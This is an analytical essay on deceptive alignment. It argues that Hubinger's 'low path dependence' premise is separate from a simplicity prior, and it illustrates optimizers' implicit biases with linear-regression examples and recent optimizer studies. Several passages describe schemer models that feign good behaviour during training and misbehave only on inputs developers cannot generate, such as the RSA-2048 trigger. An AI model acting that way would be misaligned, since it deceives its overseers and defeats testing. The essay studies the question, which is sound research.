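# Low path dependence and the simplicity prior in arguments for deceptive alignment

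## The argument from low path dependence to deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical failure of machine learning in which a model behaves well during training because good behaviour serves a different, long-term goal of its own. Researchers also call such a model a schemer. Its developers would notice nothing unusual until it could pursue that goal without anyone stopping it in time. Researchers disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce schemers. Part of the disagreement is about what, other than the training data, determines which model training produces, since many different models could do equally well on the same data.

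In an influential argument from the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger claims that if the history of a training run makes little difference to its result, training picks the simplest model that fits the data, and that for a complicated task this model has a deceptive goal. The first step combines the claim that history makes little difference with the claim that training picks the simplest model. A person could accept either claim and reject the other.

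### Why training data leave behaviour elsewhere open

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. A method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then changes them in many small steps, each of which lowers the error (the "loss") on a sample of the data. Before a run starts, developers choose a training recipe, which consists of an architecture, an optimizer such as SGD, a distribution for the initial weights, any regularization (extra penalties, for instance on large weights) and a rule for when to stop.

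The loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples, so many different functions can achieve the same loss. Suppose the inputs are strings of ten binary digits, the output is yes or no, and the training data covers 1,000 of the 1,024 possible inputs. A network that gets all 1,000 right could still give any combination of answers on the other 24, so 2^24 different functions, about 16.8 million, fit the data perfectly. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, and its training covers a far smaller share of them.

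Neural networks often do well on inputs they have not seen, which would be very unlikely if training chose at random among all the functions that fit the data. Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour some models over others that fit equally well. *Distillation of How likely is deceptive alignment* (2022), a summary of Hubinger's talk, compares inductive biases to Bayesian priors, the probabilities a reasoner assigns to hypotheses before seeing evidence. Developers add some of this bias deliberately, for example by including a penalty on large weights in the loss. Another part, called implicit bias, comes from the optimizer and does not appear in the loss.

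Hubinger illustrates the idea with an example from Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher. A network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and is then tested with the colours swapped. A network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape would score identically in training but give opposite answers after the swap. Only the inductive bias can explain why training produced one rather than the other.

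Path dependence is the extent to which a model's behaviour outside its training data depends on the course of the training run, including the random seed, the order of the data and what the network learned first. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report on deceptive alignment, Joe Carlsmith describes training as path dependent when the order in which SGD builds models has a lasting influence on where training ends up. Path dependence is low when the course of training hardly affects what the final model does, given the same data and training recipe. In answer to a question about the talk, Hubinger explained that the analysis assumes that all runs reach the same behaviour on the training data. The open question is whether they also generalize in the same way outside it.

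### Three kinds of model with the same training record

Deceptive alignment is narrower than dishonesty. Hubinger gives the example of a language model that has often seen people make a certain programming mistake and reproduces it, even though in some sense it could write the correct code. The model gives a false answer but has no ulterior motive. Cotra illustrates the difference with an analogy in which a child inherits a large business and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some want to please the child and satisfy the letter of the instructions, and some want control of the business for their own purposes and will pretend to want to help until they have it. Deceptively aligned models correspond to the third group.

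For his main argument, Hubinger sorts successful models into three classes, using an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. In the analogy, God wants humans who follow the Bible, and three very different people would do so.

An internally aligned model has the developers' objective as its own goal. In the analogy this is Jesus Christ, who follows the Bible because he wants exactly what God wants. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. This is Martin Luther, who studies the text closely to obey it, and who would change his conduct if he found he had misread it. A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated goal and behaves well as a means to it. This is Blaise Pascal, who would rather be doing mathematics but follows the Bible to the letter to stay out of Hell.

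All three understand what the developers want and act on that understanding during training, so developers cannot tell them apart by behaviour alone.

A commenter suggested testing the model on inputs that weren't used in training. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model could misbehave only on inputs that developers are unable to produce. This is possible because an input can be much easier to recognize than to generate. In an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a model waits to misbehave until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored. The model could check the factors with a single multiplication, but no developer could write a test that contained them. Hubinger expects staged opportunities to misbehave to expose some early deceptive models, but he doesn't expect them to keep working as models get better at recognizing tests.

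The same reasoning covers models that keep learning after release. Hubinger proposes drawing the line between training and deployment at the first moment when the model could do catastrophic harm faster than anyone could correct it.

### The argument step by step

Hubinger does not number the premises, but they come out roughly as follows.

1. Training environments will eventually be varied and adversarial enough that a model can do well in them only if it understands the world and understands exactly what its developers want.
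2. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned models can all reach this level of performance, so the training data do not favour any of them.
3. Path dependence is low. Similar training processes end in the same place, whatever happens early in the run.
4. Among the models that fit the data, the inductive bias favours those with short descriptions.
5. A model consists of a world model, an internal optimizer (a procedure that searches for ways to reach a goal) and a goal. All three classes need essentially the same world model and internal optimizer, so the difference in the length of their descriptions lies in the goal.
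6. If the developers' objective is complicated, the simplest long-term goal has a shorter description than either the objective itself or an adequate pointer to it.
7. Training therefore tends to produce deceptively aligned models.

Premise 1 is the assumption that, in future training, developers will find the cases in which a crude substitute for the real objective fails and add them to the data. This rules out models that rely on rough rules of thumb, so only models with full understanding remain to be compared.

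Premises 5 and 6 are where the simplicity comparison takes place. Write K for description length, the length of the shortest program that does a given job. On Hubinger's picture,

K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(internal optimizer) + K(goal).

All three classes of model need a world model and an internal optimizer, so these don't affect the comparison of their simplicity. An internally aligned model also needs a full specification of what the developers want. A corrigibly aligned model needs a specification of what to defer to, which is harder than it sounds because "whatever this person says" and "whatever the head of the company says" differ in some situations. A deceptively aligned model needs only a goal that reaches far enough into the future, and any such goal will do, whether it concerns paperclips, stamps or gold coins.

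Hubinger argues that a deceptive model need not be more complicated than an aligned one, even though it has to work out what the developers want in addition to having its own goal. It can derive their wishes from its world model each time it acts, using activations, the temporary values that a network computes while it processes an input. This takes computation, which puts deceptive models at a disadvantage in speed, but the weights don't have to hold a second copy of the objective. Robert Kirk objected in a comment that an aligned model could point to the same place in the world model just as simply. The size of any simplicity advantage remains a separate dispute.

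Hubinger also compares the classes by counting their members. There is about one way to want exactly what God wants, several ways to defer to the Bible, and a great many things that a Pascal might care about. Under a prior that gives each model a weight of 2^-K, the weight of a class is the sum of its members' weights. Hubinger holds that the weight of the simplest member approximates this sum well, and so compares the simplest goal in each class.

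*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) stresses that the case for deception depends on the condition in premise 6, that the developers' objective is complicated. The relevant complexity is how complicated the objective is given a good world model, because every candidate has one. A model trained only to predict text has a fairly simple objective, and an internally aligned predictor might be just as short as a deceptive one. In the talk, Hubinger guessed, without much confidence, that models with only this kind of training would not be deceptive. Further training on human approval could change that, since approval is a much more complicated objective.

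The talk also includes a separate argument for deceptive alignment that assumes high path dependence. In that argument, a model picks up rough substitutes for the objective early in training, and later comes to understand the objective better than those substitutes capture it. SGD can then improve performance quickly by turning the substitutes into long-term goals, because a model with long-term goals and a good understanding of training has a reason to do whatever training rewards. Hubinger leaned "a little bit" towards low path dependence but took both possibilities seriously. Showing that path dependence is high would therefore undermine only one of the talk's two arguments.

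### "Essentially the same simple solution"

The list above separates premises 3 and 4, but Hubinger presents them together in the talk. He defines the low path dependence case as one in which similar training processes converge to "essentially the same simple solution", regardless of what happens early on. He then explains that one can think of deep learning as always finding the simplest model that fits the data.

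That definition contains two claims, that all training runs converge on the same solution and that this solution is simple. Runs could all converge on a solution that is not simple. By writing "simple" into the definition, Hubinger makes any evidence of convergence also look like evidence for a simplicity bias. The main evidence in the talk is grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic goes from apparently random behaviour to an exact algorithm after a very long time. Carlsmith reports this evidence more narrowly, as a sign that models converge robustly on a given algorithm, and discusses arguments about the path of training separately from arguments about the properties of the final model. The shorter version of the argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models* combines the two claims again, saying that "a general simplicity bias" favours deception in the low path dependence case.

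The meaning of "simple" also changes during the talk. At one point Hubinger describes training as choosing, from all the models with minimal loss, the one that is simplest "according to some set of inductive biases". This is close to a tautology, because whatever training favours then counts as simple. Later, simplicity means the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. The claim that training favours simple models is then substantive, and premises 5 and 6 rely on this version, since the comparison of goals is a comparison of code lengths. If networks favoured, say, functions that change little when an input changes slightly, the first claim would still hold, but the comparison of goals would lose its basis.

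### The fair reading

Hubinger introduces the simplicity bias as a separate assumption rather than deriving it from low path dependence. When discussing the low path dependence case in detail, Hubinger says that some assumptions about the inductive bias are now necessary, and introduces a bias towards simplicity and a bias towards speed. Hubinger's stated reasons for choosing these two are that both are almost certainly present and that researchers know how to analyse them. Hubinger adds that they do not cover everything. When a listener asked whether there was any reason to think that no other biases exist, Hubinger answered that "there certainly are lots of other ones", and gave the size of the circuit that carries out a computation as an example.

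Hubinger also gives an independent reason for the simplicity assumption. Real-world data, Hubinger argues, follow a simplicity prior, so a learner whose preferences departed far from it would generalize badly. Since neural networks generalize well, their bias must lean towards simplicity. In a reply to a commenter, Hubinger extended the point to human brains, which also generalize and so must share much of the same bias. Hubinger also predicts that as developers look for models that generalize better, they will move towards more simplicity bias and away from speed bias.

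None of this depends on whether training is path dependent. A defender could concede that runs differ a good deal and still maintain that short descriptions have the advantage on average. But developers observe good generalization on test data, so it supports a simplicity bias only in the respects that test data can measure. Aligned and deceptive models score equally well on any test that developers can write. Concluding that the same bias also selects among their goals therefore requires assuming that it operates uniformly across the whole model, including the parts that tests don't measure.

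More recent work tends to treat path dependence and the simplicity prior separately. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat a trained model's motivations as the product of selection by training and a set of implicit priors. These priors include simplicity, speed, the number of possible scheming goals and the influence of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to imitate text. They discuss path-dependent arguments separately. They also observe that discussions of simplicity priors have usually concerned the simplicity of a goal alone, not of the entire configuration of weights that produces the goal-directed behaviour. In Hubinger's version, premise 5 connects the two, because if the three classes did not share the same world model and internal optimizer, a shorter goal would not guarantee a shorter model.

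### The gap in symbols

A little notation makes the separation exact. Let D be the training data, R the training recipe and h the history of a run. Let f be the function that the final model computes over all possible inputs, including those outside D. Low path dependence is the condition

P(f | h, D, R) = P(f | D, R) for every history h,

or, since nobody expects perfection, that the two sides are nearly equal. Once somebody knows the data and the recipe, learning the history as well does not change the forecast.

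A simplicity prior supplies a particular forecast. For every f that fits the data,

P(f | D, R) = 2^-K(f) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^-K over all the functions that fit, so that the probabilities add up to one. Functions that do not fit get probability zero. Each extra bit of description length halves a function's chances.

Low path dependence means that the details of a training run don't affect which function it ends in, while the simplicity prior assigns a probability to each function. Neither condition implies the other. Suppose that exactly two functions fit the data, one with a description of 100 bits and one with a description of 110 bits. The simplicity prior gives the shorter function odds of 2^10 to 1, or a probability of about 99.9%. A training recipe that ends in the 110-bit function on every run would satisfy low path dependence perfectly but violate the simplicity prior as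 badly as possible. In another recipe, the random seed could determine the outcome, with 1,024 of every 1,025 seeds leading to the shorter function. Its results across many runs would match the simplicity prior exactly, but the outcome of each run would depend on that run's history.

Description length also depends on the programming language used. For any two general-purpose languages, the description lengths of a function differ by at most a constant that is the same for every function. But the constant can be large, and a ten-bit gap between two functions in one language may vanish or reverse in another. Low path dependence involves no choice of language, which is another sign that it cannot contain a claim about K.

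The condition on histories also has a stronger and a weaker form, depending on how much h includes. If h records everything, down to the seed and the order of every batch of data, then it fixes the outcome completely (setting aside small numerical noise in the hardware). The forecast can then be the same for every h only if every run ends in the same function. If h records only the early part of a run, such as which features the network learned in the first thousand steps, the forecast could be the same for every h even though outcomes vary, because chance later in training determines the outcome. Each run would then be an independent draw from the same distribution. If one rule came up 70% of the time and another 30%, two runs chosen at random would disagree 42% of the time, and inspecting their early stages would not help predict which rule each would learn.

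The term "low path dependence" covers both situations, but they have different consequences for deceptive alignment. If every run ends in the same model, then under a given recipe either all runs produce a schemer or none does. If every run is a fresh draw, a developer faces the same odds each time and may avoid getting a schemer. The second piece of evidence in Hubinger's talk, a set of experiments that compare SGD with random sampling of weights, fits the fresh-draw picture more naturally. In those experiments, the natural measure of how likely a function is to result is its parameter volume, the share of weight settings under the initialization distribution that implement it. Whether parameter volume tracks description length is again an open question.

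An early commenter, David Johnston, found the gap in a different way. Johnston expected that taking some assumption in the path-dependent analysis to an extreme would yield the path-independent one, but could not find such an assumption. In Johnston's reading, the path-dependent analysis assumes that each step of training moves towards lower loss over all the training data, and that training never moves a model between states of equal loss. The second assumption could be changed so that training always goes to some preferred state among those with minimal loss. Johnston argues that this would still imply only that the model ends up with minimal loss, not that training strikes the best balance between loss and inductive bias. Johnston concluded that "inductive bias independence" would be a better name for the idea, and that a model of this kind would not generalize at all.

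That last step seems too strong. A rule that always selects the same preferred state is itself an inductive bias, even if we haven't specified which state it prefers, and the resulting model will do something definite on new inputs. But concluding that the preferred state is the simplest one requires a further premise.

### Eight properties under one name

Less than two weeks after the transcript of the talk appeared, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. It also listed eight properties that they suspected occur together.

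| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| A. Variance across runs | How much do final models differ when only the random seed changes? |
| B. Sensitivity to small changes in the setup | Would two labs with the same broad approach but different implementation details get similar models? |
| C. Distinct clusters | When models differ, do they fall into a few types or spread along a spectrum? |
| D. Stability of clusters | Does a model that enters one type early stay there, even after a small nudge? |
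| E. Predictive power of the mid-training model | Can somebody who inspects the model halfway through foresee the final result? |
| F. Sensitivity to early interventions | Does a little adversarial training or human feedback early in the run change the outcome? |
| G. Survival of circuits | Do the computations that a network learns early remain in the final network? |
| H. Closed-form inductive bias | Can somebody compare two finished candidates and say which is likelier, without working through training step by step? |

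Hebbar and Hubinger write that these properties could conceivably vary separately, and that they group them because they "hypothesize without proof" that the properties are correlated. They single out one pair, because using a single scale from low to high path dependence requires assuming that when a half-trained model is a good guide to the final one, other runs are a poor guide, and vice versa. They leave open whether this holds. Hubinger had already told an audience that both might be good guides at once.

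A dispute in the comments on their post shows how much the properties can diverge. One commenter offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because results replicate so well. Another answered with a small experiment on toy data, using a two-layer network 500 neurons wide. When the absolute size of the weights was penalized for only the first 100 steps or so, the network settled on a boundary between the classes that lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. Training without any penalty had given a different boundary. The same commenter pointed out that nearly all random starts might lead to one outcome, with exceptions as rare as one in 10^15, and that a simple early nudge could still produce the exception. Those odds correspond to about 50 bits, which is not much for a deliberate intervention to supply.

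The first commenter agreed with this description but declined to call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference across the runs that the training process generates. In the table's terms, variance across runs (A) can be almost zero while sensitivity to early interventions (F) is high. A scheduled change of penalty is part of the recipe, so the experiment is not evidence against low path dependence with the recipe fixed, though it is evidence against inferring from agreement between runs that the outcome could not have been different.

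Robert Kirk argued in the same discussion that path dependence is easier to establish than to rule out, because one clear difference between two models is enough to establish it, while ruling it out requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. He also thought that some training processes are path-dependent and others are not. Hubinger agreed. If so, low path dependence has to be tested for each training process, and a result for small networks on arithmetic may not carry over to a large language model.

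The properties that matter most to the argument about deceptive alignment are variance across runs (A) and a closed-form inductive bias (H). Premise 3 concerns A. Premise 4 requires H, and also requires the closed form to be description length. A process could show no variance across runs and still have no closed form. For example, training might go through the same stages every time, each building on the last, so that the outcome never changes but can be predicted only by following the stages one by one. Conversely, a closed form might assign substantial probability to many different models, in which case runs would vary widely.

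Even where a closed form exists, it may be a mixture of terms rather than a simple count. Hebbar and Hubinger allow for penalties on a circuit's size and depth, bonuses for modular structure and other terms. How such a mixture ranks two models depends on the weighting of the terms. Suppose one circuit has 40 components in 12 layers and another has 50 components in 5 layers. If each component adds one point and depth adds nothing, the 40-component circuit has the lower penalty. If each layer also adds two points, the totals are 64 and 60, and the 50-component circuit has the lower penalty. The weighting is part of the training recipe, so two recipes can produce different models from the same data even if each is entirely consistent from run to run.

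## Linear regression: optimizers that forget their history and still disagree

A model with two weights can show that the claim that history makes little difference is separate from the claim that training picks the simplest model. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 and is trained on one example, the input (1, 2) with the output 2. Any pair of weights with w1 + 2·w2 = 2 fits this example perfectly. These pairs form a line in the plane of possible weights, and the data give no reason to prefer one point on the line to another.

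Suppose both weights start at zero and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is then always a multiple of (1, 2), because changing w2 has twice the effect of changing w1 by the same amount. Three standard optimizers use this gradient in different ways.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its entry in the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, it moves from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.4), then to (0.3, 0.6) and (0.35, 0.7). Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights converge to (0.4, 0.8). Greedy coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry. Here that is always w2, so w1 never moves and the result is (0, 1). Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. Both weights rise together to (2/3, 2/3), as long as the steps shrink so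 that the weights don't keep jumping across the line.

| Optimizer | Final weights | Quantity that is smallest among all perfect fits | Prediction for the new input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.8) | Euclidean (L2) norm, √(w1² + w2²) | 2 |
| Greedy coordinate descent | (0, 1) | L1 norm, the sum of absolute weights | 1 |
| Sign descent | (2/3, 2/3) | L∞ norm, the largest absolute weight | about 2.67 |

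Repeating any of these runs gives the same weights, so each optimizer has zero path dependence. The optimizers still make different predictions for the new input, and only coordinate descent reaches a sparse solution, with some weights exactly zero. In most programming languages, "output x2" is a shorter program than "output 0.4 times x1 plus 0.8 times x2". If low path dependence implied a preference for short descriptions, gradient descent should also have ended at (0, 1).

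Each optimizer minimizes some norm, so each finds the simplest answer by its own measure. But in this sense "simple" means little more than "favoured by training". Hubinger's comparison of goals requires simplicity to mean code length, which is different from a norm.

### Why the order of the examples does not matter

For gradient descent, the result holds for any number of training examples, not just for a single example, where there is no order to vary. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give the argument for linear models with more weights than training examples in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*.

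Call the training inputs x_1, ..., x_N. The gradient of the loss on one example is a number, which depends on the current error, multiplied by that example's input. If the weights start at zero, then after any number of updates they are a weighted sum of the training inputs:

w = a_1·x_1 + ... + a_N·x_N.

The order of the examples affects the coefficients a_1, ..., a_N during training, but the weights stay in the span of the data, which is the set of all such sums. The limit of the run lies in the span too.

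Now suppose that the run converges to weights w* that fit every example, and let v be any other weights that also fit. Since v and w* give the same output on every training input, their difference v − w* is perpendicular to every x_n. It is therefore perpendicular to w*, which is a sum of multiples of the x_n. By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖v‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v − w*‖²,

so v has a larger Euclidean norm than w*. Gradient descent from zero thus ends at the unique perfect fit with the smallest norm, whatever the order of the examples, the batch size or the step sizes, provided that it converges to a perfect fit at all. Gunasekar and colleagues note that the usual forms of momentum, which carry over part of the previous step, do not change the answer either.

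This is a very strong form of low path dependence, because it holds for every order of the data, not just typical ones. The proof doesn't involve description length, and the minimum-norm solution is usually dense. For example, if a useful input appears in the data as ten identical copies, gradient descent from zero gives each copy a tenth of the weight instead of putting all the weight on one.

The starting point still matters, because gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to where it began. In the two-weight problem, a run that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.2, 0.4) and predicts 4 for the input (3, 1), while a run that starts at zero predicts 2. If the random seed draws each initial weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, the predictions vary across runs with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the initial weights are a hundred times larger,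 the standard deviation of the predictions is about 2.2. The same optimizer on the same data can therefore have low path dependence when the initial weights are small and high path dependence when they are large.

### Step sizes, and a loss that erases the start

The three optimizers in the table are all versions of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss most for its size. Gradient descent measures the size of a step with the L2 norm, coordinate descent with L1 and sign descent with L∞. Steepest descent does not always end at the perfect fit that is smallest in the norm it uses to measure steps.

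For the squared loss, Gunasekar and colleagues show that this is false. They ran steepest descent in a norm between L1 and L2 on a problem with two examples and three weights, and different step sizes led to different perfect fits. Even as the step size approached zero, the run did not reach the fit with the smallest norm. Coordinate descent can also miss the smallest L1 norm on some datasets. The table therefore shows a tidy pattern for coordinate descent and sign descent partly because its problem has only one example.

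Gunasekar and colleagues also give a case in which a single early step has a permanent effect. They use a version of natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient in a way that depends on the current weights, to fit the input (1, 2) to the output 1. They take one step of ordinary size and then infinitely small ones. For almost every size of the first step, the run ends at a different perfect fit from the one it would have reached with infinitely small steps throughout. The final fit therefore depends on how the run began, although two runs with the same step sizes would still reach the same fit.

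In classification, by contrast, the usual losses, such as the logistic and exponential losses, keep falling as the model becomes more confident and never reach zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, further training makes the weights grow without limit, and only their direction determines how the model classifies new inputs.

For the exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that steepest descent in any norm converges to the maximum margin in that norm. The margin is the score of the example closest to being misclassified, divided by the norm of the weights. The result holds from any starting point if the steps are small enough. As the weights grow, the starting point becomes negligible, and nearly all the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary.

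The optimizers still disagree here. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with a positive label. The weights then tend towards the direction (1, 2) under gradient descent, (0, 1) under coordinate descent and (1, 1) under sign descent. For the input (3, −1), coordinate descent gives a negative label and the other two give a positive one. For (3, −2), only sign descent gives a positive label. Even random starting weights have no lasting influence in this setting, so path dependence is lower than in regression, but the labels these inputs receive still depend on the choice of optimizer.

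AdaGrad is an exception. It divides each weight's update by a running total built from all of that weight's past gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that this total stays finite, so the early gradients never become a negligible part of it. The final direction can therefore depend on the starting point and the step size even with the exponential loss.

### Dense or sparse, depending on the initial scale

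The scale of the initial weights, like the choice of optimizer, can change which solution training finds. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar et al., 2020) studies this effect for gradient descent in simple multilayer networks. At large scales, training stays in the "kernel" regime, where the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. At small scales, it enters the "rich" regime, where the implicit bias can be quite different and can favour sparse solutions.

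The two-weight problem shows the effect if each weight is rewritten as a difference of two squares, w = a² − b². The model can still represent exactly the same functions, but gradient descent now adjusts a and b. Let every a and b start at the same value α, so that w1 and w2 both start at zero as before. With very small steps, the weights during training are

w1 = 2α²·sinh(s) and w2 = 2α²·sinh(2s),

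where s grows from zero until the model fits the data. The function sinh is almost a straight line near zero and almost exponential further out. When α is large, a small s is enough to fit the data, w2 stays close to twice w1, and the result is close to the minimum-norm answer. When α is small, s has to become large, and by then w2 has far outgrown w1.

| Initial value α | Final weights | Prediction for (3, 1) |
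|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 1.02 |

For each value of α, every run ends at the same weights, so path dependence is zero. But changing α can move those weights from dense to almost perfectly sparse. In an earlier paper with the same title, Woodworth, Golan and colleagues (2019) also showed the transition in matrix factorization and in multilayer nonlinear networks.

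Gradient descent on the original weights is not biased toward sparse solutions, but gradient descent on a layered version of the same model is, if the weights start small. A defender of the simplicity bias could use this result to argue that deep networks, which also have many layers, might have a similar bias that plain regression lacks. They would then have to show that the bias exists under the training methods developers actually use.

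### Do deep networks behave this way?

Part of the theory carries over to nonlinear networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves, for a class of these networks trained with shrinking step sizes, that Adam is biased towards a large L∞ margin and Muon towards a large margin in the spectral norm. Adam is a widely used optimizer that rescales each weight's update separately. Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, and the spectral norm measures the most that a matrix can stretch an input. In *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, Chen, Li and Liu (2025) reach the related conclusion that Muon combined with weight decay implicitly limits the spectral norm of the weight matrices.

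But these margin results for networks are weaker than those for linear models. They show that training tends towards points that satisfy the standard conditions for a best margin, but a network can have many such points. The optimizer's norm narrows the set of possible outcomes but doesn't determine which one a given run reaches, so the course of training can still matter.

Controlled experiments show that the choice of optimizer affects which rule a network learns. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, trained two-layer networks to separate one central cluster of points from two clusters on the other side, one higher and one lower. The best possible boundary is bent. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary based only on horizontal position, while Adam learned a bent one based on both coordinates.

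They also prove a version of this result for an idealized setting in which Adam, without its averaging over past steps, reduces to sign descent. Under gradient descent, every neuron ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, whatever direction it started in. Under sign descent, about half of the neurons that push the output towards the two-cluster class end up pointing diagonally upwards and half diagonally downwards, depending on where each one started. The direction of a single neuron is therefore path-dependent, but the function a wide network computes is hardly path-dependent, because the proportions and the boundary barely change from one random seed to another.

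In another experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, and added a patch to each image, coloured according to its class. They then swapped the patch colours in the test images. The network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of these images correctly, and the one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly. The SGD network also agreed with a purely linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network. SGD's stronger bias towards simple rules made it generalize worse here, but Vasudeva and colleagues point out that such a bias can help when the test data resemble the training data.

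Differences like these can arise even when optimizers start from the same weights, as Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) show in a small experiment in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They trained networks on three image tasks in sequence with SGD, AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and Shampoo, which takes account of how changes to different weights interact. In each of ten trials, all three optimizers had the same starting weights. Shampoo's networks forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. The networks had a single hidden layer, and Pascanu and colleagues present their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a finished method. They argue more broadly that an architecture determines which functions a network can represent, while the optimizer helps determine which of them training can reach.

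It is less clear whether SGD's simple rules are also the ones with short descriptions. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compare SGD with Muon in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, and they say DeepSeek used Muon to train DeepSeek-V4. In their theory of simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. They call gradient descent's gradual build-up a simplicity bias and argue that Muon gains its speed by giving up this bias.

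Dragutinović and colleagues tested the idea on images that contained both a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also gave the label. On test images where the digit and pixel indicated different labels, the SGD network's predictions matched the digit more often than the pixel, and the Muon network's matched the pixel more often. A program that reads the label from the pixel's position is much shorter than any program that recognizes handwriting, so SGD should have preferred the pixel if it favoured short programs. In this experiment SGD's bias is better described as a preference for the stronger signal. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon became the better optimizer for learning the digit.

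In their other experiments, SGD's bias does favor short descriptions. They trained a small linear network to apply one rule to inputs in seven formats and give outputs in seven formats, but showed it only 14 of the 49 combinations. Trained with SGD, the network learned the shared rule and got the unseen combinations right. Trained with the simplified Muon, it memorized the combinations it had seen, although its training loss was just as low. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, gave a similar result when trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2, while the one trained with Muon performed poorly. In both experiments one general rule covers many cases, so the short description is also the strong shared pattern.

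Quintin Pope's research review, *QAPR 4 inductive biases*, reaches a similar view of what "simple" means for neural networks. The review describes networks that learned a simple linear feature and memorized the examples it misclassified, even though a slightly more complex feature would have classified everything correctly. Pope takes this as a sign that neural networks' simplicity bias differs from a bias towards short programs, since a list of memorized exceptions makes a program long.

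These experiments used small networks, and Dragutinović and colleagues say that they do not answer the question for large ones. They add that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with plain SGD, because training becomes unstable. This limits what we can infer about large language models from results about SGD. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* made much the same complaint in 2022, observing that large systems use AdamW and that its weight decay seems to be a strong part of the inductive bias.

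Even naming the optimizer can leave the training recipe underspecified. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) shows this for Muon in linear classification. In its ideal form, Muon gives equal strength to every direction in a layer's update. Practical versions first divide the gradient by its size plus a tiny constant, usually 10^-7, to avoid dividing by zero. They then approximate the ideal update with a fixed number of iterations (five by default).

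Wu and colleagues prove that with these two details Muon eventually selects the same solution as gradient descent, the one with the maximum margin in the Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm of all the entries of a matrix). Late in training the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, so the divisor hardly changes from one step to the next, and Muon's updates become almost proportional to the gradient. In one example, a two-by-two problem, gradient descent gives two directions weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and ideal Muon gives them equal weights. If the constant is zero and Muon uses a single round of the simpler approximation they study, the ratio is about 1.57 to 1.

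The theorem describes the limit of endless training with sufficiently small steps. A real run may stop long before its gradients are small enough to show this behavior, so the theorem is consistent with experiments in which Muon and SGD learn different things. In that limit, though, a constant added for numerical stability can determine which of two inductive biases training ends up with.

### A temporary penalty and two meanings of path dependence

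Regression also helps explain the dispute, described earlier, over a network that was trained with a brief early L1 penalty (a penalty on the absolute size of the weights) and whose boundary still showed the effect 5,000 steps later. The commenter who reported the experiment had chosen simple data, a very wide network and exact gradients, conditions that should favour path independence.

The same thing happens with two weights. With a penalty of 0.2·(|w1| + |w2|) added to the loss, gradient descent settles at (0, 0.95). When the penalty is removed, the weights move to (0.02, 0.99) and stay there however long training continues. This is a perfect fit, but it predicts 1.05 for the input (3, 1), while the minimum-norm fit predicts 2. Without the penalty, every update is a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can move towards the line of perfect fits but not along it. Permanent weight decay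 would slowly pull the weights back towards the minimum-norm fit, so how long an early change lasts also depends on the rest of the training setup. A nonlinear network has more freedom to drift than this model, and we can't conclude from 5,000 steps that its new boundary was permanent.

The regression problem makes it easy to compare the two meanings of "path dependence" in that dispute, which are variation across ordinary runs and the response to a deliberate change. With initial weights of about 0.01, predictions vary by about 0.02 across ordinary runs. The temporary penalty moves the prediction by 0.95, more than forty times as much. A researcher who only repeated the ordinary run might never see the outcome that the penalty produces.

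Hebbar and Hubinger associate low path dependence with pessimism about early interventions because they consider the final result overdetermined. Gradient descent from a small start is a counterexample, since its runs agree almost perfectly and yet a brief early change has a lasting effect. Even if every ordinary run of some recipe produced a schemer, a small change early in training might still prevent it.

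Another participant in the discussion suggested as a compromise that path dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for "specific representations and behaviours". The regression problem fits this description. Gradient descent brings the training loss to zero every time, but its prediction for (3, 1) is 2 when it starts at (0, 0), 4 when it starts at (1, 0), and 1.05 after the temporary penalty.

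## Random sampling of networks: selection by parameter volume

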